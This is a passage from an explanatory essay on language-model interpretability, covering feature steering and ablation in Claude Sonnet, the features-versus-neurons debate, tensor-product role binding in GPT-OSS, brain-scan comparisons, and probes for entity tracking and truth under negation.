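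The famous reply may also be less remarkable than it sounds. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of a language model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model wrote that it was someone or something other than an AI. These replies don't show that the model has a neuron for each character. So we learn little about the bridge feature from Sonnet giving up its usual description of itself, and much more from it describing this particular bridge.

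Another steering experiment in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is more convincing because the predicted result was more precise. One feature was active for computer functions that add numbers, even for a function that contained no plus sign but called another function that did. The researchers showed Sonnet a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for the output for 1 and 2. Sonnet normally gave the correct answer, 2. When they set the addition feature to five times its maximum, Sonnet answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum. Five times the maximum is unnatural too, but a merely confused network would have been unlikely to give exactly the answer that addition gives.

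### Information, use and error

The bridge feature may represent the bridge, or it may just tend to occur when the bridge comes up. In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for a state to count as a representation. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. Beckmann and Queloz describe stricter versions of the second condition, from Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026). On these versions, the state must play a causal role in the mechanisms behind the model's robust behaviour concerning the thing, and the system's use of the state must explain why the system succeeds at its task.

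The feature carries information about whether the bridge has come up. The Wikipedia sentences, the pictures and the ratings all support this, at least for strong activations.

But this standard is easy to meet. Beckmann and Queloz raise the concern that any system that predicts a complicated process well will have internal variables that correlate with parts of it. For example, a program that learns to predict an ice-cream seller's takings from the date, the cloud cover and the number of people on the beach will probably contain a number that rises and falls with the temperature, because that is an efficient way to make the prediction. Few people would conclude from this alone that the number is about temperature in the way a thought about the heat is.

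Beckmann and Queloz think steering answers the doubt about whether Sonnet uses the feature, because it shows that the feature is a causal lever that the system "actively exploits". Steering does seem to show that the feature affects what Sonnet says. It is less clear that Sonnet exploits the feature, since steering shows what happens when someone else sets it to a very high value. Steered Sonnet also claimed to be the bridge, which is hardly a success that the feature could explain. A better test of Yetman's and Williams's conditions would be to set the feature to zero and see whether Sonnet can still name the orange bridge in San Francisco.

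Templeton and colleagues ran this kind of test, called an *ablation*, on other features. They gave Sonnet the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and it gave "Sacramento" a higher probability than "Albany". They then set the active features to zero one at a time to see how much each contributed to this difference. The five with the largest effects were features for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which roughly match the steps a person would go through. When the sentence was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still affected the output, but those for California and Los Angeles hardly did.

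These features were at their ordinary strengths before the researchers removed them, so the result is better evidence that Sonnet uses them than anything that happens when a feature is set to ten times its maximum. It also shows that strong activity is a poor guide to importance. The Lakers feature was only the seventieth most active, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The researchers admit that they partly cherry-picked the example, and for some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate steps. Still, if Sonnet uses its Lakers feature to answer questions about Bryant, it probably uses its bridge feature in a similar way, though the evidence for the bridge is more indirect.

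**Error.** Lisbon has a red suspension bridge that resembles the Golden Gate. Suppose a photo of it strongly activates the feature. To call this an error, we need a reason to say that the feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge rather than for large reddish suspension bridges in general. If a state stands for whatever activates it, it can never be wrong. It is also unclear whether the feature's weak activations for other San Francisco sights are errors. Templeton and colleagues suggest that they may reflect low confidence that the bridge is present, a related idea, interference from overlapping directions or a flaw in the autoencoder, and only some of these would be mistakes by Sonnet.

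Something other than the feature's own activity therefore has to determine when it is correct. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge the system's uses of a concept. This seems too weak a requirement, since people could also judge that ELIZA was wrong to say sorry to a user who wasn't sad. Another possibility is that the feature's function is to indicate the bridge. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, training can give it this function. The steered Sonnet would then be like a car with an empty tank in which somebody holds up the fuel gauge's float. The reading is wrong despite the tampering, because the gauge is there to show how much petrol there is. But training can have selected the feature for indicating the bridge only if this helped Sonnet with its task, so the argument that the feature can be wrong depends on the argument that Sonnet uses it.

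### Concepts, states of the world and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding in language models.

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of one thing. The bridge feature does this for a name, a Greek sentence and a photo. A feature for eyes in another study responded to the word in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes on a screen.
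- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of facts as they change. Othello-GPT's record of the board is the sort of thing that belongs here.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule. The small network that stopped relying on memorised sums and learned to add with sines and cosines had reached this level for clock arithmetic.

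Calling the first level "understanding" is generous, because a system that recognises the bridge in every form may know nothing else about it. But Beckmann and Queloz claim only that such features serve some of the functions that concepts serve for people, and that claim seems well supported.

They also argue that models still rely on memorised passages and shallow associations alongside these mechanisms. It therefore makes little sense to ask which level language models in general have reached. We have to ask which mechanism produced a particular answer.

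Finding a concept in a model doesn't show that the model used it for an answer that a word association could also have produced. When Sonnet read the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was the one for the bridge itself. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks in general. If Sonnet completes "the Golden Gate" with "Bridge", the feature for phrases containing "Golden Gate" might be enough to produce that answer.

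### Features or neurons?

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can explore and steer features, lists sparse autoencoders for newer open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. But the enthusiasm of 2024 didn't last. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Teams that analysed the same model got different features, and using features for practical tasks such as detecting lies generally worked no better than simpler methods.

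*Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that the smallest autoencoder found one feature for San Francisco, the middle one split it into two, and the largest split it into eleven, although all three were applied to the same model, Sonnet. If the number of San Francisco features depends on the size of the autoencoder, it isn't obvious that any of them is a unit that Sonnet itself uses.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. One standard example of a muddled neuron, from an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* summarises Cammarata's new explanation that both contain a pointed V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes reduce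 its activation.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. A preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. Each neuron has two poles because Cammarata counts its positive and negative activations separately. The blogger thezvi rightly warns in *I Can See Everything* against reading this as a rise from 1.7% to 90%, since the two figures don't measure the same thing.

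Other recent work also favours neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder features do. The evidence had seemed to favour features in 2024, when Templeton and colleagues compared random neurons with random features and found the neurons much harder to interpret. They also found that 82% of the features they checked had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

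Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several examples still look like mixtures. The Lisbon bridge raised a similar problem. If we can stretch a label to cover everything that activates a neuron, every neuron will have one meaning and no neuron will ever be wrong. Cammarata's V-shape label is better because it predicts what else the neuron should respond to, and a response to round shapes could have counted against it.

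Neurons and single directions may both be the wrong units. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* argues that many concepts form curved shapes in a network's activations. For example, the days of the week lie on a loop, which fits the way the week repeats.

This dispute makes little difference to whether Sonnet has information about the bridge, because a pattern across thousands of neurons can carry that information as well as a single neuron can. It matters more for use and error. If Sonnet's later layers respond to something that only overlaps with the direction the autoencoder found, then training selected that other thing, and the feature we have been discussing only approximately describes it.

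### What the bridge feature can be wrong about

Suppose all these doubts have good answers and the feature does represent the bridge. Sonnet then reads "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco", "The Golden Gate Bridge is in Chicago" and "Is the Golden Gate Bridge in Chicago?" The feature should be active for all three, and correctly so, because all three are about the bridge.

So the feature can be wrong about whether the bridge has come up, as with the photo from Lisbon, but not about where the bridge is, because the concept of the bridge on its own asserts nothing. To be wrong about the location, Sonnet would need a state that represents the bridge as being in, say, Chicago. Having a Chicago feature active at the same time isn't enough, since it would also be active for the question of whether the bridge is in Chicago. Simply adding concepts together also doesn't record which role each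 one plays, a problem that Zhang and McCoy (2026) illustrate with sequences of numbers in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*.

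## Who did what to whom: whether language models build sentence meanings

A language model with features for cats, dogs and chasing still needs some way to record which animals do the chasing. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*. Brains face it too, because any network that processes "Cats chase dogs" has to connect each word with its role in the sentence.

Adding up the words won't do it. Suppose each word has a list of just two numbers:

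- cats = (1, 2)
- chase = (0, 2)
- dogs = (3, 1)

"Cats chase dogs" then comes to (1 + 0 + 3, 2 + 2 + 1) = (4, 5). "Dogs chase cats" also comes to (4, 5), so no later step in the network can recover who was chasing whom.

A network could instead have one pattern for cats as the subject and an unrelated one for cats as the object. But with 50,000 words and 20 positions in a sentence, it would need a million patterns, and what it learned about cats chasing things wouldn't help it with cats being chased.

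### Pairing each word with a role

In the late 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more economical solution, the *tensor product representation*. Each role in the sentence gets a list of numbers too, for example:

- subject = (1, 1)
- object = (1, −1)

To pair a word with a role, we multiply every number in the word's list by every number in the role's list. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗. For cats as the subject, it gives

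cats ⊗ subject = (1 × 1, 1 × 1, 2 × 1, 2 × 1) = (1, 1, 2, 2).

We then add up the pairs. The table leaves out the verb, which is the same in both sentences.

| | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject pair | cats ⊗ subject = (1, 1, 2, 2) | dogs ⊗ subject = (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Object pair | dogs ⊗ object = (3, −3, 1, −1) | cats ⊗ object = (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

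The sums differ, and we can get the words back out of them. With these two roles, the subject is the average of the first two numbers followed by the average of the last two. For "Cats chase dogs" that gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the list for cats. For "Dogs chase cats" it gives (3, 1), the list for dogs. (Exact recovery requires that no role's list is a mixture of the others', so adding a role for the verb would take lists of at least three numbers.)

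Nobody builds language models this way. But training might lead them to something similar, because a network that mixes up cats and dogs will often predict the next word badly.

### Replacing a network's activations with a formula

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested this idea on networks not designed to use tensor products. Their method has four steps.

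1. *Record.* They run the network on many inputs and save its activations.
2. *Assign roles.* They decide in advance which pairs each input contains, such as (spy, subject), (helped, verb) and (poet, object).
3. *Fit.* They train the formula W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b to come as close as possible to the saved activations. The f's are lists for words and the r's are lists for roles. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, so no single number in it has to belong to the subject or the object.
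4. *Replace.* They put the formula's output in place of the network's own activations and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

The formula doesn't fit every network with every choice of roles. The team first tried the method on ten small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the networks got at least 99.98% of tests right using the formula's output. The results were poor when the roles counted only from the left, even though that would have been a sensible way to store a list. They were also poor when every letter had the same role, which ignores order. But ignoring order worked well for networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter.

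The team then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They looked at the activations for the full stop, the first point at which a model has seen the whole sentence. A separate decoding network learned to rebuild the sentence from those activations. It rebuilt sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly for every model and layer tested, and did just as well when it received the formula's output instead of the activations.

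For longer sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word order fitted the model's representations at the full stops better than roles based on grammatical position. The full stop therefore seems to hold mainly a record of which word came where. A stored copy of the text contains the same information, so this record is some way from a representation of meaning. These tests also have the usual weakness of probes, which is that the decoding network used the information but the language model might never do so.

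### Six tasks for GPT-OSS

To find out whether a language model uses such pairs itself, the team gave one of the seven, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, six kinds of problem:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms, such as working out what follows from "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters"
- predicting what a short program in the language Python will return
- turning an active sentence into a passive one
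- moving a sentence from the past tense to the present
- turning a statement into a yes-or-no question

GPT-OSS correctly answered 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passives and over 96% of the problems in each of the other tasks. The researchers then replaced its activations with the formula's output at every token of the problem and in every layer, except for wording that was the same each time. The model had to answer from that output.

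Its accuracy barely changed. The largest drop on any task was 2.36%, in arithmetic. The most successful version of the formula treated each token's activations as containing that token and all the earlier ones, each paired with a role specific to the task. When GPT-OSS reaches "poet" in "The spy helped the poet", for example, the activations there also include the spy as the subject. Versions that put only one word in each token's activations did worse.

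The researchers supplied the roles using their own procedure for analysing each problem, so the result concerns how GPT-OSS stores the structure of a sentence and leaves open how it works that structure out. McCoy and colleagues also point out that a formula can succeed even if it contains distinctions that the network lacks. It is therefore important to change one part of the structure at a time.

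### Moving an adjective

In a sum of pairs, one can take out a single pair and put in another. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the team made this change to GPT-OSS's own activations:

new = old − (polite ⊗ object's adjective) + (polite ⊗ subject's adjective)

Here each pair also goes through W, and the researchers made the change at every token that should carry information about the adjective. If GPT-OSS uses these pairs, it should behave as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When asked for the present tense, it should write "The polite economists stop the tourists".

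This worked in 98.0% of cases. Moving a whole relative clause from one noun to the other worked in 95.8%, even though a verb inside the clause then had to change from singular to plural. Moving phrases such as "near the famous runner" worked in 89.2%. The average across 31 kinds of change in all six tasks was 90.3%.

When the researchers changed only the activations of the word itself, swapping one word for another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to keep a word's identity mostly in that word's own activations and spread its role over the rest of the sentence. Changes that respected word order but not grammatical structure mostly failed. So although the full stops mainly recorded word order, GPT-OSS relied on more than word order to rewrite sentences.

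The million-patterns theory could still explain some of these results, because the formula might have learned one arbitrary pattern for "polite" with the subject and another for "polite" with the object. To rule this out, the team held back certain combinations while fitting the formula. For example, they might fit it on sentences with "scientist" only as an object and other nouns as subjects, then use it to predict the activations for a sentence with "scientist" as the subject. The formula can do this if the language model combines words and roles in a regular way, but not if the model stores an unrelated pattern for each combination.

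The researchers compared the results with a generous standard for guessing, which assumes the guesser knows which words are left over but not where they go. Such a guesser would place three words correctly one time in six. The formula did substantially better than this for all seven models' full stops and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, at least when several combinations were new.

This doesn't show that a language model can handle a word in a position where the word never appeared in its training. GPT-OSS's training data presumably included "scientist" as a subject many times, and only the formula was built without such examples. In earlier experiments by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop regular pairs only for combinations that appeared in their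 training, which would explain both findings.

### Is this grammar or meaning?

Subject and object are grammatical roles, or positions in a sentence. Changing "The dog bit the postman" to "The postman was bitten by the dog" changes the subject but not who bit whom. BIT(dog, postman) records the biter and the bitten, which linguists call *thematic roles*. A meaning representation needs thematic roles, and a system could represent grammatical roles very accurately without representing thematic ones.

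The three rewriting tasks don't settle whether GPT-OSS has thematic roles. Anyone who knows English can turn "The glimp frobbed the dax" into "The dax was frobbed by the glimp" without any idea of what happened to the dax. A program needs to know much more grammar than ELIZA did to do this well, but it doesn't obviously need a better grasp of meaning.

The Python task seems to be better evidence. Each problem defines two lists of letters, x and y, then applies a function, such as reversal, to one of them. The lists work like a very small situation, and the right answer depends on them. When the researchers edited the activations so that a letter moved from one list to the other, GPT-OSS gave the answer for the new lists in 95.0% of cases. When they changed which function the program called, the model also gave the new answer 95% of the time. This comes close to a representation whose value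 depends on the situation and that the system uses.

McCoy and colleagues didn't try the equivalent experiment for English, which would be to swap the dog and the postman in the activations and check whether the model changes its answer about who needs the plaster. They therefore have strong evidence that GPT-OSS tracks sentence structure, but more indirect evidence that it represents the event described.

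### Thirty readers in a scanner

Another 2026 study, *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, seems to point the other way. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki compared eight transformers with the brains of 30 people. (This is James Fodor, not the Jerry Fodor who helped invent semantic markers.) The people read 108 sentences four times each in a powerful 7-tesla brain scanner, with occasional questions to check their attention.

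The sentences came in six groups of 18, and the sentences in each group shared many words. One group started from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added details, saying for example that the equipment was awkward and came up from the basement. Others replaced a word, such as changing "brought" to "sold". In the most important variants, the words swapped roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

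The researchers then measured how similar the brain's activity was for each pair of sentences. They did the same for each computer model, using one list of numbers per sentence, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean the brain and the model ranked all the pairs in the same order, 0 that the rankings were unrelated, and −1 that they were opposite.

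Every approach correlated positively with the brain's language areas over all 5,778 pairs, which isn't surprising, because most pairs have different words. The table shows the results for the 918 pairs within groups, where words are similar and structure matters more.

| How the approach represents a sentence | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Average of the word lists, ignoring order | −0.204 |
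| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between the words | 0.047 |
| Separate word lists for each thematic role | 0.070 |

The transformers did better than a plain average of the words, but worse than either approach with explicit structure. Their main fault was treating sentences with swapped roles as too similar. Even the best correlation, 0.070, is tiny. Brain scans are noisy, so nobody would expect a correlation near 1, but this result is better evidence that roles matter to the brain than that this particular approach captures how the brain represents them.

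*When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a second comparison in more detail. About 500 people online rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. Within groups, their ratings correlated at 0.639 with the transformers' similarity scores and at 0.698 with those of the role-based approach. The OpenAI model in the study again rated swapped sentences as more similar than people did, while the role-based approach rated them as less similar than people did.

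The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate each pair. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than any other method's. The role-based approach, which matched the brain best, relied on GPT-4, a transformer, to decide which words were the agent, the patient and so on.

### Why both results can be right

The two studies measure different things, and the example of the cats and dogs shows how much these can differ. Researchers often measure the similarity of two lists of numbers by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the tensor product sums (4, −2, 3, 1) and (4, 2, 3, −1), the cosine is 20/30, or about 0.67.

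Now make the two roles more alike, with subject = (1, 0.1) and object = (1, −0.1). The sentences become

- "Cats chase dogs": (4, −0.2, 3, 0.1)
- "Dogs chase cats": (4, 0.2, 3, −0.1)

Their similarity is 24.95/25.05, or about 0.996, so anyone who compared the complete lists would conclude that the sentences were practically the same. But the subject can still be recovered by adding half the first number to five times the second, then doing the same with the last two. For "Cats chase dogs", this gives 2 − 1 = 1 and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, which are the numbers for "cats". For "Dogs chase cats", it gives the numbers for "dogs". A later layer of a network could easily do this calculation.

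McCoy and colleagues asked whether the structure is there and whether the model uses it. Fodor and colleagues asked whether the structure makes up as large a part of the overall similarity as it does in people. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, as in the example. Reducing a sentence to a single list may make the second test even harder to pass, since GPT-OSS seems to spread role information over many tokens.

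Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine structure and word meaning into a sentence representation like the brain's. They say their results don't show that transformers fail to represent roles. The conclusion is reasonable, with some reservations. The published reviews of *When word order matters* raise the concern that the sentences may also differ in how they look on the screen, and the graph-based approach did match the visual areas best. One reviewer asked for separate results for the swapped sentences. The researchers declined because they wanted to compare types of pair and would have had too few pairs left. The claim about swapped sentences therefore depends partly on what can be read off the plots.

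### Does a model have to resemble a brain?

Human brains are the only things everyone agrees can understand English sentences, so it is natural to look for something similar in a machine. But what counts as similar depends heavily on the measure. HealthDay's *Study finds human language processing mirrors how AI understands words* reports on a study in which people listened to a 30-minute podcast. Ariel Goldstein, who led the study, was surprised by how closely the order of events in the brain matched the order of a language model's layers.

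*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* found that when researchers use language models to predict brain activity, most of the success comes from the meanings of the content words and little from their order. A model could therefore predict brain activity well while treating "The dog bit the postman" and "The postman bit the dog" alike, so a high score doesn't show that it has grasped who did what.

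A low score doesn't show that understanding is missing either. In the scanner study, people's ratings of the sentences had almost no correlation with the brain data, which puts them between the transformers and the role-based approach. The raters and the people in the scanner were different groups with different tasks, which may partly explain the low correlation. But nobody would conclude that the raters hadn't understood the sentences.

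There is also a question of which part of the brain a model ought to resemble. The main results come from the language areas, and Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues think those areas manage only shallow understanding. If they are right, a perfect match there would still leave out the situation that the sentence describes. (The results for the rest of the cortex were very similar, so this affects what a match would mean more than whether there is one.)

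The brain may use something like tensor products. Lalisse and Smolensky (2021), in *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, reanalysed scans of people who had read sentences such as "the cat chased the dog". They found that the patterns for words in different roles overlap rather than each occupying a separate patch of the brain. McCoy and colleagues think their method could test the idea further, but they make no strong claims about brains yet.

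Even if the brain turned out to work quite differently from a language model, it would be unfair to require the model to work like the brain. Small networks can add by different procedures, and it would be strange to say that one of them can't add because its procedure differs from another's. The same seems true of keeping track of who bit whom. Someone who thinks, like Searle, that understanding depends on the brain's biology will disagree, but matching the brain's pattern of similarities wouldn't satisfy them anyway, since a program could do that too.

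We can fairly require a system to respond correctly to the difference between the two sentences. By that standard, overly similar lists are sometimes a failure. Many search tools turn a question and a collection of documents into lists of numbers and return the documents whose lists are most similar to the question's. If someone looks for cases of postmen who bit dogs, such a tool may return hundreds of cases of dogs that bit postmen. Its lists might contain enough information to work out who bit whom, but the tool only measures how similar they are.

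## The key in the chest: whether language models register what is true

Even a complete record of who did what to whom can leave something out. Suppose a story describes a chest that contains only an old key, then continues, "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty. The story doesn't state this, and the grammar of its sentences doesn't reveal it, but anyone who has followed the story knows it and would be puzzled if the next sentence had them take an apple out of the chest.

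Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used stories like this to test whether language models keep track of the situation a text describes. (This is Belinda Li. Kenneth Li led the first study of Othello-GPT.)

### What a probe can ask about the chest

A text usually leaves many situations open. If a statement is true in all of them, the text has made it true, and if it is false in all of them, the text has made it false. Otherwise its value is unknown. For the story about the key, that gives:

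| Statement | After "The only thing in the chest is an old key" | After "You pick up the key" |
|---|---|---|
| The chest contains the key | true | false |
| The chest contains the apple | false | false |
| The chest is empty | false | true |
| Somebody has eaten the apple | unknown | unknown |

Li and colleagues looked for these values in the activations of BART and T5, two older transformers in which one part reads the text and another writes the continuation. They used texts from TextWorld, which generates text adventure games, and Alchemy, a collection of instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers.

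1. *Train.* They gave the models, which had already learned from ordinary text, extra training on predicting how the game or the instructions continue. The models never saw a list of the facts.
2. *Record.* They froze the weights, ran new texts through the reading part, and averaged the activations of the tokens that mention the thing in question, such as "chest".
3. *Ask.* They also ran the statement itself, such as "the chest is empty", through the same model and averaged its activations.
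4. *Classify.* A linear probe received both averages and had to say whether the statement was true, false or unknown. (In Alchemy nothing is unknown, because the text begins with the contents of every beaker.)

The table shows how often the probe was right, in percent. "Things" counts a thing, or a pair of things, as correct only if the probe got every statement about it right. "Situations" applies the same rule to the whole scene.

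| Source of the answer | TextWorld: things | TextWorld: situations | Alchemy: things | Alchemy: situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 95.2 | 48.7 | 75.0 | 7.6 |
| T5 | 96.9 | 53.8 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
| Network trained only on these texts | 81.2 | 14.4 | 62.8 | 1.5 |
| Network with random weights | 74.5 | 11.3 | 64.9 | 0.4 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 74.1 | 9.7 | 62.7 | 0.0 |
| Guess the most frequent state | 81.8 | 1.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 |

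Always guessing the most frequent state, without reading the game, gets 82% of the things in TextWorld right (last row), which makes the language models' scores for things less impressive. The scores for whole situations separate the models from the guesses much more clearly, but they also show how patchy the record is. Small errors add up. If a scene involved 20 things and pairs, and the probe got each right 96.9% of the time independently, it would get the whole scene right only 0.969²⁰ ≈ 53% of the time.

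Most of the ability seems to come from training on ordinary text. T5 reached 94.3% for things in TextWorld without any extra training on the games, well ahead of a network trained only on the games.

### Two empty beakers

To test whether the models use this information, Li and colleagues switched from the chest example to the beakers. They wrote two texts that describe the same beakers in the same words, except that the first text ends with the first beaker being drained and the second ends with the second beaker being drained. They ran the model on both texts. Then, in the first text's activations, they replaced the ones for the words describing the second beaker with the matching activations from the second text.

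Those words are identical in both texts. They might say, for instance, that the second beaker has two units of green. So the swap can add only what the model has worked out from the rest of the text, which is that somebody has drained this beaker. (BART and T5 can store this at the beaker's first mention because their reading part lets each token draw on later tokens. In most current language models, tokens can draw only on earlier ones.)

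If the model uses the mixed activations as the probe suggests, it should behave as if both beakers were empty, even though no text produced those activations. A sensible next instruction would then leave both beakers alone. T5 wrote such an instruction 75.4% of the time with the mixed activations, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% with the unmixed activations from the two texts. For BART, the figures were 57.7% with the mixed activations and 20.4% and 16.1% with the unmixed ones.

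So the models seem to use this information, though the experiment involved only simple artificial sentences about a few beakers. It also doesn't show whether the models' mistakes come from errors in their record of the situation. However, tests of language models' predictions in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) suggested that the models either don't capture the situation or don't use it.

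Othello-GPT's record of the board passed the same two kinds of test, a probe and an intervention, with far higher accuracy but in a far simpler world. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, mention later work suggesting that such records are collections of learned rules of thumb rather than a single unified model of the board. That would help explain why the records are patchy, though they can still be about the board.

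Li and colleagues' probe classifies whole, prewritten statements. Feng and colleagues (2024) built *propositional probes*, which assemble statements from parts. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", these probes read the names and jobs from the activations, then use a separate signal to match each name to a job, producing statements such as WORKS-AS(Greg, nurse). The probes were trained on simple English sentences but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. When gender bias or a planted instruction led the model to answer wrongly, the probes' statements still tended to match the text.

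### Working it out only when asked

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model updates its record after every sentence, as SHRDLU updated its list of blocks. They used seven numbered boxes. A text says what is in each box, then describes changes. Somebody puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2, and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue it.

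The researchers trained two kinds of probe on the activations of that final "the". One kind predicted which box, if any, held a given object. For objects that the text had mentioned, it was right less than 30% of the time in the language model CodeLlama-13B, where chance was about 12%. The other predicted only whether the object was in the box that the question was about, and was right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was about 50%. The model apparently gathers the information about one box when it reaches the question, rather than keeping an up-to-date list of all seven.

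Even then, the model doesn't seem to go through the changes in order. If it did, earlier layers should represent the earlier contents of the box and later layers the final contents, but the researchers found no such sequence.

They also worked out how the model deals with removals. It marks the *object* as removed without tying that mark to a box, and the mark makes it less likely to name the object later. In the standard test this shortcut works perfectly well, because each kind of object occurs only once. But it should fail in other cases, so the team wrote some:

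- The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49%.
- Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text says to remove the one in Box 0. The models left out the other pill in 56% and 27% of cases.
- The text removes the peach and later puts it in another box. CodeLlama left it out in 62% of cases, but Llama in only 1%.

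The hat test is slightly unfair, since a person might assume the speaker had named the wrong box. The failures with the pills are harder to excuse. When the researchers erased the mark, the missing pill came back in nearly three quarters of these failures, so the mark does seem to cause them.

Working out the answer only when asked isn't a fault in itself. The party program also stored a few facts and worked out the rest when a question came in. In the pill example, though, the model's answer depends on the wrong thing. It can give the same answer for two situations that differ in which pill is gone, so it only approximately evaluates what the text says.

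*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes a related mechanism for stories in which things change places. These studies look inside models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the results may not carry over to the largest ones. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even models with fewer than a billion weights can track entities, and that models do this better than people in natural stories.

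Models can also avoid the problem by writing things down. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 tracked changes better when they wrote out their reasoning, while older models often lost track after a certain number of steps. If a model writes down the contents of every box after each move, it has an up-to-date record in its own text and doesn't have to combine many changes at once to answer a question.

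### "Not" and the early truth probes

Unlike "The chest is empty," which is true or false within a story, "Paris is in France" is true or false in the actual world, and a model can classify it only from what training left in its weights. Researchers have looked for a pattern in the activations that separates true statements about the world from false ones.

In one of the first attempts, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes did well on new statements. But Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" in earlier work, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training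 on other negated sentences.

A toy example shows how a probe can go wrong like this. Suppose the activations for a statement were just two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if the city and the country belong together and −2 if they don't. A probe that has only seen sentences without "not" has no reason to prefer one number to the other, so it may well use both:

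| Statement | Activations | Probe's score: first + 2 × second |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in China (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 |
| Paris is not in China (true) | (1, −2) | −3 |

If a positive score means "true", the probe classifies the first two sentences correctly and the other two incorrectly, even though the first number contained the information it needed. Training on both kinds of sentence would have made it ignore the second number.

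Something similar happens in real models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple statements without "not". From the fourth layer on, the probes separated true statements of this kind from false ones almost perfectly, but between the fourth and tenth layers they got the negated versions almost exactly backwards. The problem went away in the middle layers. The early layers may register mainly whether the things mentioned go together, and the model may take "not" into account only later.

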